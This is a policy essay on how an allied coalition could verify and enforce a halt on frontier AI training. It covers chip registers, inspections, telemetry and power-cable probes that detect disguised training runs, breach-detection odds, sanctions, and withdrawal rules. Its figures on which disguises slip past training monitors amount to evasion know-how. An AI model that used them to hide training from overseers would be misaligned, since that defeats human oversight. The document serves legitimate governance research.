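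Chips could be built to run only while several governments keep renewing their permission. Such chips would reveal little about anyone's work, but they would let allies stop a cluster without entering the building. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one suitable device, a secure processor attached to existing chips, in less than two years. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, estimate that verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, and later perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre.

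The Pentagon would never let The Hague switch off computers that American forces needed in a war, so military chips would probably need an exemption. Allies would have their own doubts about American locks on the other chips, because Crypto AG sold them encryption machines that the CIA had rigged. They already rely heavily on American hardware. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the government-backed AI infrastructure projects in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. Allied engineers would therefore have to help design the locks and take random samples apart.

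Putting American chips in allied countries would let the hosts monitor deliveries and electricity use directly, and cut the power. But to bring the American share of the world's computing power from 72 per cent down to half, companies would have to move almost a third of their chips out of the country. Classified work, which allies most want to inspect, would stay in the United States. The critique of Plan A also warns that governments could use their control over each other's computers in unrelated disputes. A host might threaten to cut the electricity over tariffs, for example. Countries with spare electricity and close ties to Washington, like Canada or Norway, could host some of the chips, but this would work better as a supplement than as the main safeguard.

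Whistleblowers could reveal why a project exists and who ordered it, which meters cannot show. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for many kinds of claim. American law protects intelligence employees who report wrongdoing to an inspector general or to Congress through approved channels, but an employee who took classified evidence to the Dutch embassy could go to prison. Congress could create a legal channel to the coalition's inspectors, limited to breaches of the halt, and let witnesses settle abroad with their families. The intelligence agencies would strongly oppose this, because they could not control what a witness told the inspectors. Of the five measures, this channel would probably do the most to deter a small project, which inspectors might never find by looking at buildings.

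The easiest measure to start would be for each company to publish a list of its sites, chips and electricity use, which allies could compare with factory records and satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests what such images reveal at sites in the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The images can show construction and signs of operation, but not what a chip is computing. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that aggregate figures, such as the share of chips used for training, would probably not be enough against a determined cheat.

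The accounts could still limit military secrecy. The Pentagon would not publish where its chips were, but it might agree to cap their number at, for example, 1 per cent of the American stock. Allies could check the cap without learning the chips' locations. They would add up all deliveries, subtract the chips in civilian data centres and those that inspectors had seen destroyed, and confirm that the remainder stayed under the cap. On the rough estimate above, a stock that small would need well over ten years to reach the end of the model's takeoff, provided nobody replaced its chips with faster ones.

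## How allies could inspect one another

Subtracting civilian chips from total deliveries works only if someone has counted the civilian chips correctly. Every member, not just the United States, would have to let the others do that counting on its territory. Under such mutual inspection, members check one another's facilities and records, directly or through a body they run jointly.

Most plans for inspecting AI assume two rivals, each eager to catch the other cheating. Allies would probably gain access to each other's facilities more easily, but they might not want to find violations.

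### One inspection cycle

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains most of the procedure an allied coalition would need. Suppose a Japanese company runs a data centre with 5,000 H100s.

1. Japan registers the site's location, the type and serial numbers of its chips, and how they are connected. It updates the register at least every 90 days. If the company wants to train a model with more than 10²² FLOP, Japan reports the run beforehand and gives inspectors supervised access to the code and data.
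2. The joint body compares the register with other records. Nvidia's sales figures should also show 5,000 chips. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they should draw up to 7 megawatts. If the electricity meter shows 10, someone has to explain the other 3, which could power about 2,100 more chips.
3. Inspectors visit some sites on a schedule and others at random. They count chips, check seals and cameras, and compare the operator's logs with a sample of the work the chips did.
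4. A member that suspects a site, declared or not, asks for a challenge visit. Japan has 24 hours to open the doors, and meanwhile officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. No country has to accept more than 20 of these visits a year.
5. A member can also lodge a complaint. Japan must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the joint body can ask for more documents, hold closed technical meetings or send inspectors.

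Scher and colleagues also try to keep chips from disappearing from the register between visits. Their proposal would require governments to give 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips, and would count a broken chip as working until officials certify its destruction. Without that certification, a company could report 500 chips as scrap and install them somewhere else.

Allies should change the draft's rule that every member of the Executive Council must agree to a challenge visit, because it would let the United States veto a visit to its own sites. Scher and colleagues modelled these visits on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention a visit goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

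### Telling training from ordinary use

Counting an ally's chips does not show whether they are training a model or running a finished one. Running a model takes only forward passes, in which data flows through the model to produce an answer. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the model's internal numbers should change, and an update that changes them. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and the update briefly lowers power use. Chips that train a large model together also exchange far more data than chips that only run one.

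A site's total electricity use is a poor indicator of AI training, because power data alone cannot distinguish training from climate simulation or financial modelling (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Measurements on individual chips work much better. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, their software identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy. When they disguised the training in ways that were new to the software, accuracy in the hardest cases fell to between 43 and 87 per cent.

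The software also raised a false alarm in about 3 per cent of the runs that were not training. At that rate, in a data centre that had 10,000 chips and only ran models, it would wrongly flag about 300 chips at any moment. Inspectors would therefore have to look for patterns across many chips.

A cheating operator could also fake the readings, because they pass through software it controls. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping their own probe around a chip's power cables and sampling the current 10 million times a second. Five seconds of data were enough to tell training, ordinary AI use and other computing apart with 97 per cent accuracy. They also tried four disguises and caught three at least 99 per cent of the time. They caught the fourth, which mixed ordinary use with small updates to a few of the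 model's parameters, 48 to 88 per cent of the time. That rose to at least 98 per cent when they added a rule that looked for a dip in power.

That fourth disguise would be more useful for secretly improving an existing model than for training a new frontier model, because it changes only a small part of the model. Reinforcement learning is also hard to detect, even without a disguise, because much of the computing goes into letting the model attempt tasks, which looks like ordinary use.

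Inspectors could also make training impractical instead of trying to detect it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into small groups, for example of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the data that groups must exchange to train a large model together. Engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment.

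The methods differ a lot in how soon a coalition could use them:

| Method | What it can do | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, with seals and cameras | Confirm that declared chips are still in place | Ready |
| Interviews and whistleblower schemes | Reveal hidden sites and false declarations | Nearly ready, but results depend on who talks |
| Electricity meters for whole sites | Show how hard a site is working, but not on what | Ready |
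| Slow connections between groups of chips | Prevent large training runs | Needs minor changes to equipment |
| Readings built into chips | Identify training | Tested on nine kinds of chip, but not yet tamper-proof |
| Probes on power cables | Identify training | Tested on a single chip |
| Recorders on a site's network cables | Show whether declared work matches the data going in and out | Designed but not built |
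| Repeating a sample of declared work | Test the operator's records | Needs computers that both sides trust |

Even the feasibility of locating chips remotely is in dispute. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require companies to track advanced chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told one of the bill's sponsors that it could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

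Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect cheats to get around the technical methods until researchers have improved them substantially, whereas whistleblower schemes and interviews need little preparation. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a blogger who says he is not an expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would allow the data centres to reopen. The MIRI draft similarly requires chips that inspectors cannot check to stay off. A coalition that started in 2026 would therefore cost its members more than one that waited for the tools, though waiting is also dangerous.

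### The odds of noticing a breach

Suppose members have declared 100 sites and one member is breaking the rules at one of them. Inspectors visit ten sites at random each quarter and have a 0.8 chance of noticing the breach if they visit that site. Their chance of detecting it is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 in any one quarter and 1 − 0.92ⁿ within n quarters, which is 28 per cent within a year and 63 per cent within three years.

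| Sites visited each quarter | Chance of noticing on a visit | Caught within one year | Caught within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 15% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 28% | 63% |
| 20 | 0.8 | 50% | 88% |
| 40 | 0.8 | 79% | 99% |

Better records can help inspectors as much as more visits. If electricity data narrowed the search to 25 sites, including the one breaking the rules, ten visits a quarter would also give a 79 per cent chance of catching it within a year.

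A fixed rotation has the advantage that inspectors would reach all 100 sites in two and a half years and catch the breach with 80 per cent probability. But an operator they had just visited would know it was safe from inspection until the next round. The coalition could inspect every site eventually and also choose some at random each quarter, including sites inspectors had just visited.

Even quarterly visits to every site would be too infrequent to stop a training run. A site with 1,000 H100s could reach the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent, so even the slowest disguised run would finish in about 38 days. Inspectors can find a breach afterwards from logs and broken seals, but stopping one in progress requires cameras or meters that run continuously.

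These odds apply only to declared sites, because undeclared sites are not in the draw. If a cheat were equally likely to use either kind of site, forty visits a quarter would catch it within a year only 39 per cent of the time. The chance would be lower for a careful cheat, which would choose an undeclared site.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains why small hidden sites are hard to find. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look odd on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that, after thorough tracing of sales, roughly a million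 of the world's 20.2 million AI chips would still have no known owner.

Insiders could reveal some of what satellites miss. If 50 people worked at a hidden site and each had a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64 per cent. This assumes that they decide independently, but a government would pick loyal people and watch them. Staff at several companies knew about the Toshiba sales, and one man reported them.

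### When friends inspected friends

Researchers have mostly designed AI inspections for adversaries. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), for example, draws on past cooperation to explore what Washington and Beijing could check. Four organisations show how friendly governments behave when they have to inspect one another.

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has inspected civilian nuclear material in its member states since around 1960. It has well over a hundred inspectors, who work for the European Commission and not for their home governments. They may at any time enter any place that holds such material. If an operator refuses, the president of the EU's Court of Justice must decide within three days whether to compel access. Material meant for defence is exempt, so the inspectors have no authority over French nuclear weapons.

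Euratom has acted against companies in large member states. In 1990 the Commission put the German fuel maker Advanced Nuclear Fuels under outside administration for four months after the company mistakenly shipped enriched uranium to the United States. In 2006 the Commission formally warned the operator of Britain's Sellafield plant about its accounting for nuclear material.

Euratom was much less open about its worst embarrassment, the loss of a uranium shipment in 1968. A ship carrying 200 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate left Antwerp for Genoa and never delivered its cargo, which almost certainly went to Israel. Euratom had cleared the shipment as a sale between companies in two member states, and discovered the loss too late to recover the uranium. The Commission and friendly governments agreed to keep quiet, and the affair stayed secret until a former US Senate adviser revealed it in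 1977. Since the 1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has also checked Euratom's work, which makes such a loss harder to hide.

In 1954 West Germany promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and its neighbours set up the Western European Union's Agency for the Control of Armaments, partly to verify this. The agency had a few dozen staff in Paris. It sent governments annual questionnaires and visited depots and factories on the European mainland, but not in Britain.

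France did the most to weaken the agency. It never ratified a 1957 convention that would have given companies legal protection during inspections. Without that protection, the agency could visit private factories only with consent and weeks of notice. France also refused to let the agency monitor French nuclear weapons. Germany's partners repeatedly relaxed the limits on its conventional arms when it asked, and abolished the last of them in the 1980s.

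The agency never reported a serious German breach, and there may have been none to find. But in 1989, after American intelligence had found the evidence, the German government had to admit that a German company, Imhausen-Chemie, had helped Libya build a poison gas factory. The agency had no reason to look for this, because Germany had promised only not to make such weapons on its own territory. A halt coalition that inspected data centres but not exports or foreign subsidiaries would leave the same gap.

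Argentina and Brazil both ran secret nuclear programmes until the 1980s. In 1991 they founded the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), whose inspectors from each country inspect the other's sites. It has about 20 permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro and can call on roughly 100 inspectors, about half from each country.

Neither ABACC nor the IAEA, which inspects the same sites, has reported a diversion of nuclear material, so there is no sign that Argentina and Brazil have covered for each other. But both countries had exposed and abandoned the most worrying parts of their programmes before ABACC began, so it has never had to confront a government determined to cheat. Its record is stronger evidence that neighbours can tolerate inspections for decades than that they would catch a violation.

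The roughly 40 members of the **Financial Action Task Force (FATF)** review one another's laws against money laundering. A team of officials from several governments studies a country's records, spends about two weeks there and defends its draft report before the full membership. FATF then publishes the report with grades. It can also put a country on a "grey list". Economists at the IMF estimated in 2021 that this reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

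FATF members have been willing to embarrass one another. In 2000 FATF threatened to suspend Austria for allowing anonymous savings accounts, and Austria abolished them. Turkey, also a member, was on the grey list from 2021 to 2024. The United States received the lowest possible grade in both 2006 and 2016 for letting people own companies anonymously. Congress passed a law against this only in 2021, and in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The reviewers were not lenient with the most powerful member, but it was able to ignore them for fifteen years. Reviewers judge laws and institutions instead of searching bank accounts, so a good grade does not prove that a country's banks are free of laundered money.

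### Inspectors who work for competitors

Companies' complaints that inspection could expose their secrets deserve to be taken more seriously than most objections to it. A halt coalition would send Korean engineers into Japanese factories and French engineers into American data centres, and what they saw would be valuable to companies in their home countries. The most valuable secret, a finished model, would fit on a few portable drives, and stealing it could also help someone break the halt.

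One remedy is managed access, in which the host hides whatever inspectors do not need to see. In 2004 Brazil let the IAEA examine the pipes and valves around its uranium centrifuges but hid the centrifuges themselves behind panels. For data centres, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the operator read everything a network recorder sends to inspectors, to confirm that it contains only hashes. If the operator had falsified one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 randomly chosen originals in a secure facility would expose it with 96 per cent probability.

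Companies would also have to trust the inspectors' equipment. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in every thousand security devices meant for AI chips. If someone had slipped 1,000 rigged devices into the supply, this would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Teams of inspectors from different countries would help prevent theft and favouritism, because each inspector would have colleagues from two other countries watching. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing a representative of each major bloc at factories that make the devices. The MIRI draft lets the inspected country approve the whole team, which it could use to stall. It would be safer to let each country strike a few names from a standing list once a year, long before anyone knew which site the inspectors would visit.

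The more a host hides from inspectors, the less likely they are to detect a breach. If secrecy halved their chance of noticing a breach on each visit, the chance of catching it within a year would also fall by nearly half. The coalition could let companies hide more only if they also accepted more visits or better meters.

### Allies who would rather not know

The odds would fall just as much if inspectors still noticed the same breaches but their superiors suppressed half of the findings. Euratom's silence about the missing uranium shows that this can happen. Governments may also be unwilling to request inspections. In the first quarter-century of the Chemical Weapons Convention, none requested a challenge inspection, even though several accused others of cheating. Requesting one amounts to a public accusation, which would be even more awkward among allies.

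Random visits avoid much of this, because nobody has to accuse anyone. The coalition could extend them to undeclared buildings by picking a few at random each year from a list of sites with enough electricity to run a large cluster. A member that suspected a site could add it to the list in confidence.

Inspectors' independence also depends on who employs them. ABACC and FATF borrow people who will go back to jobs in their own governments. A Dutch official on loan might hesitate to write a report that annoyed the US government just before the Netherlands had to negotiate with it over export licences. Euratom's inspectors are permanent EU staff, so their careers depend less on any one government. The joint body could give halt inspectors long contracts and bar them from working for an AI or chip company for some years afterwards.

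Automatic publication would do the most to prevent a cover-up. The joint body could publish the result of every inspection after, for example, 30 days, unless two-thirds of members voted for a delay. The report would give the site, the date, any discrepancy in the number of chips and whether the operator had explained it, but would omit code and customer data. Military sites, where even allies would have limited access, could appear only as a total. Publication cannot make a powerful member obey, as the United States showed with FATF, but the other members could no longer pretend they didn't know what inspectors had found.

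### Could the AI security institutes supply the staff?

Forty visits a quarter is 160 a year. If each takes five inspectors eight working days, including travel and the report, the coalition needs about 32 full-time inspectors. Keeping two people at each of 100 sites day and night would take about 1,000 inspectors, because filling one post around the clock requires about five people.

Governments already employ some suitable experts. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and several others have institutes that test advanced AI models. In 2024, ten members, including the United States and the EU, formed an international network of these institutes. The British AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Together the institutes could probably spare 32 people, but not close to 1,000.

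The institutes would also need new skills. Their researchers know how to test what a model can do, which would help them judge whether a training run matched its declaration. They have less experience counting chips, reading electricity meters or spotting false invoices. Data-centre engineers, auditors and customs officers could do most of that work after some training, with the institutes' experts on call for difficult cases.

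Independence is the harder problem. The institutes generally need companies' permission to test models before release, and a company might withdraw it if the same people could shut down its data centre. Several institutes also belong to ministries that promote the AI industry, a conflict of interest similar to that of Japan's export officials in the Toshiba case. Institute staff should therefore move to the joint body for several years rather than inspect for their institutes.

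Countries without a frontier developer might be good places to recruit inspectors, since they have fewer companies that could profit from a stolen secret. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) argues that Australia should provide verification. Inspectors would have to visit companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan most often, but neither has its own seat in the institutes' network, though the EU represents the Dutch. If most inspectors came from the network, the two would be opening their most valuable factories to teams they had little part in choosing.

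## Penalties, withdrawal and the problem of a defecting leader

Publishing a violation does not stop it, so once inspectors report one, the other members have to decide how hard to press a government they trade with and may rely on for defence.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council can respond to a confirmed violation by demanding more monitoring or the surrender of hardware before it turns to sanctions or force. The United States could use its council veto to block a finding against itself.

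An allied coalition should at least deny the accused member a vote on its own case, but that may not be enough. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights only after all the other governments agree that it has seriously breached the EU's values, and for years Hungary and Poland promised to protect each other. Requiring a two-thirds majority of the other members would be safer.

A coalition should be able to stop dangerous work before ruling on whether anyone has broken the agreement. The MIRI draft lets inspectors pause a declared training run that alarms them. A coalition could extend this power to any site, so that operators switch off the chips before governments debate penalties.

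### A ladder of responses

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that long-lasting arrangements tended to punish minor offences lightly and serious or repeated ones more heavily, a pattern she called graduated sanctions. A light first penalty lets someone who made a mistake stay in the group and reminds everyone that others are watching.

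*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) compared later studies with Ostrom's principles. Communities with graduated sanctions managed their resource successfully in 13 of 20 cases, and those without in 4 of 16. The difference was larger for monitors who belonged to the community or answered to it. Communities with such monitors succeeded in 27 of 28 cases, and those without in 2 of 10.

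These are only correlations, and people who already trust each other may find it easier to set up both. Cox and colleagues also cite a study in Zimbabwe in which villagers preferred negotiating to imposing penalties. Another study compared three forest communities in India whose rules all included graduated penalties. Only the one that strictly enforced them managed its forest well.

A halt coalition could use a ladder like this:

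| Response | A breach it might suit | Who pays for imposing it |
|---|---|---|
| Private notice with a deadline | Filing a register of chips late | Almost nobody, though a cheat gains time |
| Publication | Failing to explain missing chips | Any member whose intelligence source the report exposes |
| Loss of votes | Refusing an inspection | Members that usually vote with the offender |
| Loss of compensation | Licensing a forbidden export | Nobody outside the offender's country, since the others save money |
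| Loss of new chips and cloud access | Training above the limit | Chipmakers and cloud companies that lose a customer |
| Tariffs and other trade measures | Continuing despite the other penalties | Importers and consumers, and exporters if the offender retaliates |

The coalition should impose severe penalties for some first offences. A villager who takes too much firewood does limited damage, but a government that secretly trains a frontier model might cause a catastrophe the first time. The coalition should cut off that government's chip supply immediately and reserve private notices for mistakes it can correct.

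### Why allies let each other off

Punishment is a public good too, since every member benefits if an offender returns to compliance, no matter who paid for the penalty. In the earlier eight-member example, each of the other seven gains 0.5 when the small member complies. Suppose a trade penalty costs 1 to impose and is certain to work. A country that imposes it alone ends up 0.5 worse off, so it would rather wait for someone else to act. If all seven share the cost, each pays 0.14 and ends up 0.36 better off. The coalition should therefore agree in advance how to share the cost, including the cost of helping exporters that suffer retaliation.

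Military cooperation is harder to share among members. Japan hosts about 50,000 American troops, and no other member could provide replacement bases, so American officials would be tempted to overlook a Japanese breach that did not look urgent rather than penalise it.

An indispensable supplier can also threaten to retaliate. The Netherlands buys relatively few AI chips, so losing access to them would do it limited harm. But ASML's engineers keep lithography machines running in Taiwan and South Korea, and the Dutch government could order them home. Washington could respond by cutting off ASML's supply of American light sources. Since each side could do the other serious damage, they would probably settle for a lighter penalty than the rules required. Toshiba kept most of its American market even after its subsidiary's illegal sales to the Soviet Union, because American companies needed its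 parts.

The EU's budget rules show that a club can have penalties and never use them. Members are supposed to keep their deficits below 3 per cent of GDP, and countries that use the euro can be fined if they don't. In 2003 the European Commission proposed moving France and Germany to the last stage before a fine, but finance ministers voted the proposal down, as the Brussels think tank CEPS (2016) recounts.

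In 2016 the European Commission could have sought fines of up to 0.2 per cent of GDP for Spain and Portugal under the EU's excessive deficit procedure. It chose not to, a month after Britain voted to leave the EU. Commissioner Pierre Moscovici said that even symbolic sanctions "would not have been understood by the public" (DW). EU governments then set the fines at zero and gave both countries new deadlines (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Excessive deficit procedure*). No country had ever paid such a fine (auf dem Brinke, *Q&A*, 2016).

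Even the maximum fine, 0.2 per cent of GDP, might not deter a supplier country. For the Netherlands, it would be about €2.4 billion, at most a fifth of the sales ASML might lose each year under a halt.

### Withholding money from Hungary

The EU has been tougher when it could withhold money. In December 2022 it froze about €6.3 billion of regional funding for Hungary over concerns about corruption and the rule of law, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). The decision needed only a qualified majority of governments, so Hungary could not veto it.

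But Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, could veto other EU decisions. In December 2023 the Commission released a different €10.2 billion on the eve of a summit at which Hungary planned to link decisions on Ukraine to its EU money (Portfolio, *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary*, 2023). The Commission said that Hungary had carried out the required judicial reforms, but the timing made the release look like a trade for Hungary's cooperation on Ukraine.

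Hungary lost €1.04 billion of its frozen EU funds when they expired at the end of 2024, the first time the EU had enforced such a loss. Orbán had threatened that December to veto the EU's budget, according to Fortune's *Billion-euro blow for Hungary’s Orban as frozen EU funds are lost* (2025).

The dispute eased only after Hungarians elected a new government in 2026. Péter Magyar had promised to recover the money, and his party won a large enough majority to pass reforms quickly, as BNN Bloomberg's *European Union unlocks billions in funding for Hungary after rapid reforms* (2026) describes. In October EU governments ended the 2022 measures and released €4.2 billion, according to Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026). The rest of the original €6.3 billion had presumably expired. The freeze probably helped Magyar win, but Hungary's economy was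 also stagnating.

Annual compensation payments to suppliers would give a halt coalition the same power, since it could stop the payments without having to collect a fine. But withholding money took almost four years and a change of government to work in Hungary, and a halt coalition might not have that long. It also works only against members that receive money, and the United States would mostly be paying.

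### Leaving with notice

A member could also leave lawfully. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None sets criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its goal. Most have goals that governments want to maintain permanently, so the omission does little harm. But many supporters of a halt want it to end once someone knows how to build superintelligence safely. If the treaty does not specify who decides when this has happened, the United States might announce that its own companies had solved the problem.

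Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the training limit. The conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke acknowledges that under any fixed term, companies expecting the limits to lapse would spend the last years preparing to race.

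A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre to house the chips. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so members would have just enough time to respond. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements, so most require longer. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would include no right to withdraw.

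Finke assumes that all NATO members and China sign, and that the main danger comes from outside the agreement. In an allied coalition, the danger could instead come from a member that leaves, in which case four months' notice looks short. An Emirati company that already had 100,000 H100s could match the largest training runs of 2026 about five weeks after its government's notice expired, without building anything. If the Netherlands left, the coalition could not replace ASML even in several years.

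A longer notice period would also give governments time to change their minds. The Netherlands took 299 days to form a government after its 2021 election, so with a shorter period, a Dutch cabinet could announce the country's withdrawal, lose an election and see the withdrawal take effect before its successor took office. The MIRI draft's 12 months would suit allies better.

But a government that believed an outsider was about to build superintelligence would not wait 12 months, and might break the treaty instead. The coalition could give it a lawful alternative by letting members vote to raise the limit for everyone within a few weeks, while a country withdrawing on its own would still have to wait the full 12 months.

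The MIRI draft also requires a departing state to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. This might work for a country that has imported a few thousand chips, but Taiwan would not agree to give up TSMC's best factories, and the United States would not agree to give up most of the world's AI chips. A more realistic rule would make departing members repay recent compensation and return any chips they received because they were members.

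Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and developed nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They suggest stronger measures, such as remote off-switches or placing data centres in third countries, which could seize them.

### If the United States breaks the halt

The United States would be the hardest to punish for a breach, because it has the most chips and its allies depend on it for defence. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* sets out the most developed plan for restraining a superpower from outside. Middle powers are countries such as Britain, Japan and Germany, which have influence but cannot match the United States or China.

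Under the plan, members would sign an agreement without waiting for either superpower. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of non-members' AI services. If a country pursued more dangerous research, members would move together from stronger export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and then complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, the agreement would recognise a right of self-defence. Because all members would act at once, a superpower's retaliation would be spread across them.

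The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. America's main allies could not meet both conditions alone, because the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia together have roughly 30 per cent of the world's GDP but only about a tenth of its population. They would need India, or several other large countries, to join.

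The alternative is what *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power sides with a superpower and hopes that its ally wins the race. The superpower would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a major war. If the chances of these were 60, 70 and 80 per cent, each assuming the previous ones had happened, the chance of all three would be about 34 per cent. Even then, the smaller ally would have no defence if the winner decided to ignore its sovereignty.

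These percentages are invented, and an ally might reasonably prefer the wager if it thought control was likely and the alternative was to lose American protection. Chatham House argues that alignment with a superpower can be the most rational choice for a country with acute security threats or limited technical capacity, although it leaves the country vulnerable if the superpower's priorities change. Estonia might accept that risk because it fears Russia more than it fears American AI.

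Critics of the middle-power plan object that Washington could deal with the members separately. It could offer South Korea lower tariffs or threaten Taiwan with less military support, making early defection attractive to each. A co-author accepted that the first version of the plan had not dealt with this, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. The co-author also thought leaders would need to be deeply convinced of the danger, because more superficial motives would be easy to undermine.

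Heavy penalties would not solve this by themselves. The remaining members would have to punish an ally while under American pressure themselves, and governments would hesitate to join an agreement that would punish them heavily for leaving. Helping whichever member Washington targeted first would probably work better. An EU law adopted in 2023 already lets the bloc retaliate jointly when a foreign government uses trade to coerce one of its members.

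### What the allies could withhold

America's allies have several ways to put pressure on it, all of them expensive:

| Lever | Effect on the United States | Cost to the allies |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment and repairs | New factories would stall and existing ones would gradually produce less | ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose American customers, and ASML could lose its light sources |
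| High-bandwidth memory | Production of new AI processors would fall sharply | South Korea would lose sales and perhaps American military protection |
| Chip manufacture | Most deliveries of new AI processors would stop | Taiwan would lose its biggest customers and risk losing support against China |
| Access to markets | American AI and cloud companies would lose foreign income | European businesses would lose services that they use every day |

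Taiwan has the most leverage but would take the greatest risk by using it. The EU could restrict market access with less danger to its own security, but it could not quickly replace American cloud and software services.

None of these measures would disable chips already in the United States. If the country's estimated 14 million H100-equivalents could all work together, they would match the largest training run of 2026 in about six hours. An embargo would therefore do little to stop an American president who openly decided to build superintelligence with existing chips. It would work better against a small secret project that needed years of new deliveries, or as a threat that made a president hesitate before starting.

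Allies could respond faster if they shared control over the chips themselves, or if American data centres stood where other countries could easily attack them, an idea Forethought's newsletter also discusses. A president willing to accept either arrangement would probably be less likely to cheat anyway, but the arrangement would bind later presidents, who might be more willing to cheat.

### Who may resume training after a breach?

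The treaty should specify whether a breach frees the other members to resume frontier training. If it doesn't, a loose standard in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties may apply. Under the convention, each member may suspend its own obligations if another's serious breach radically changes every member's position. A government could plausibly argue that a secret superintelligence project meets that standard.

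**Any member may resume.** This rule needs no vote and could deter a rival that fears a race from defecting. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a similar withdrawal rule, under which one member's notice ended the treaty for all five. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

In a halt coalition, this rule would let a minor breach by Belgium release the United States from its obligations. It would also give any government that wanted to leave a reason to exaggerate another member's violation.

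If only a vote could release members from the limit, it would be harder for one government to use a small or doubtful breach as an excuse. The delay need not be dangerous, because in Gan's model members need about seven months to respond to a cheat, and a vote within two weeks would take up only a small part of that time. The accused member should not vote. The vote could also release members only partly, for example by allowing one joint project under inspection while the limit stayed in place for everyone else. But a government that thought it was about to lose a race might ignore the result.

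**The rest continue without the defector.** The Paris Agreement on climate change has survived two American withdrawals in this way. MIRI argues that a halt can also work without every country if its members control advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. That is convincing for a small defector such as Portugal, but if the United States left, the remaining members would keep most of the factories and lose most of the chips, and their restraint alone could not prevent superintelligence.

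Even so, most allies have too little computing power to gain much by resuming. They could continue the halt, giving up a race they were unlikely to win, and still demand that the United States rejoin. China would face a different choice if it had joined, because it might be able to catch up.

By default, the other members should therefore continue the halt. They should vote on resuming development only if the defector could realistically reach superintelligence, and no member should be released automatically. The treaty should also set terms for a defector's return, as the EU did for releasing Hungary's money. An American president could reopen the data centres to inspectors and switch off the chips, but the inspectors could probably never confirm that every copy of a forbidden model was gone.
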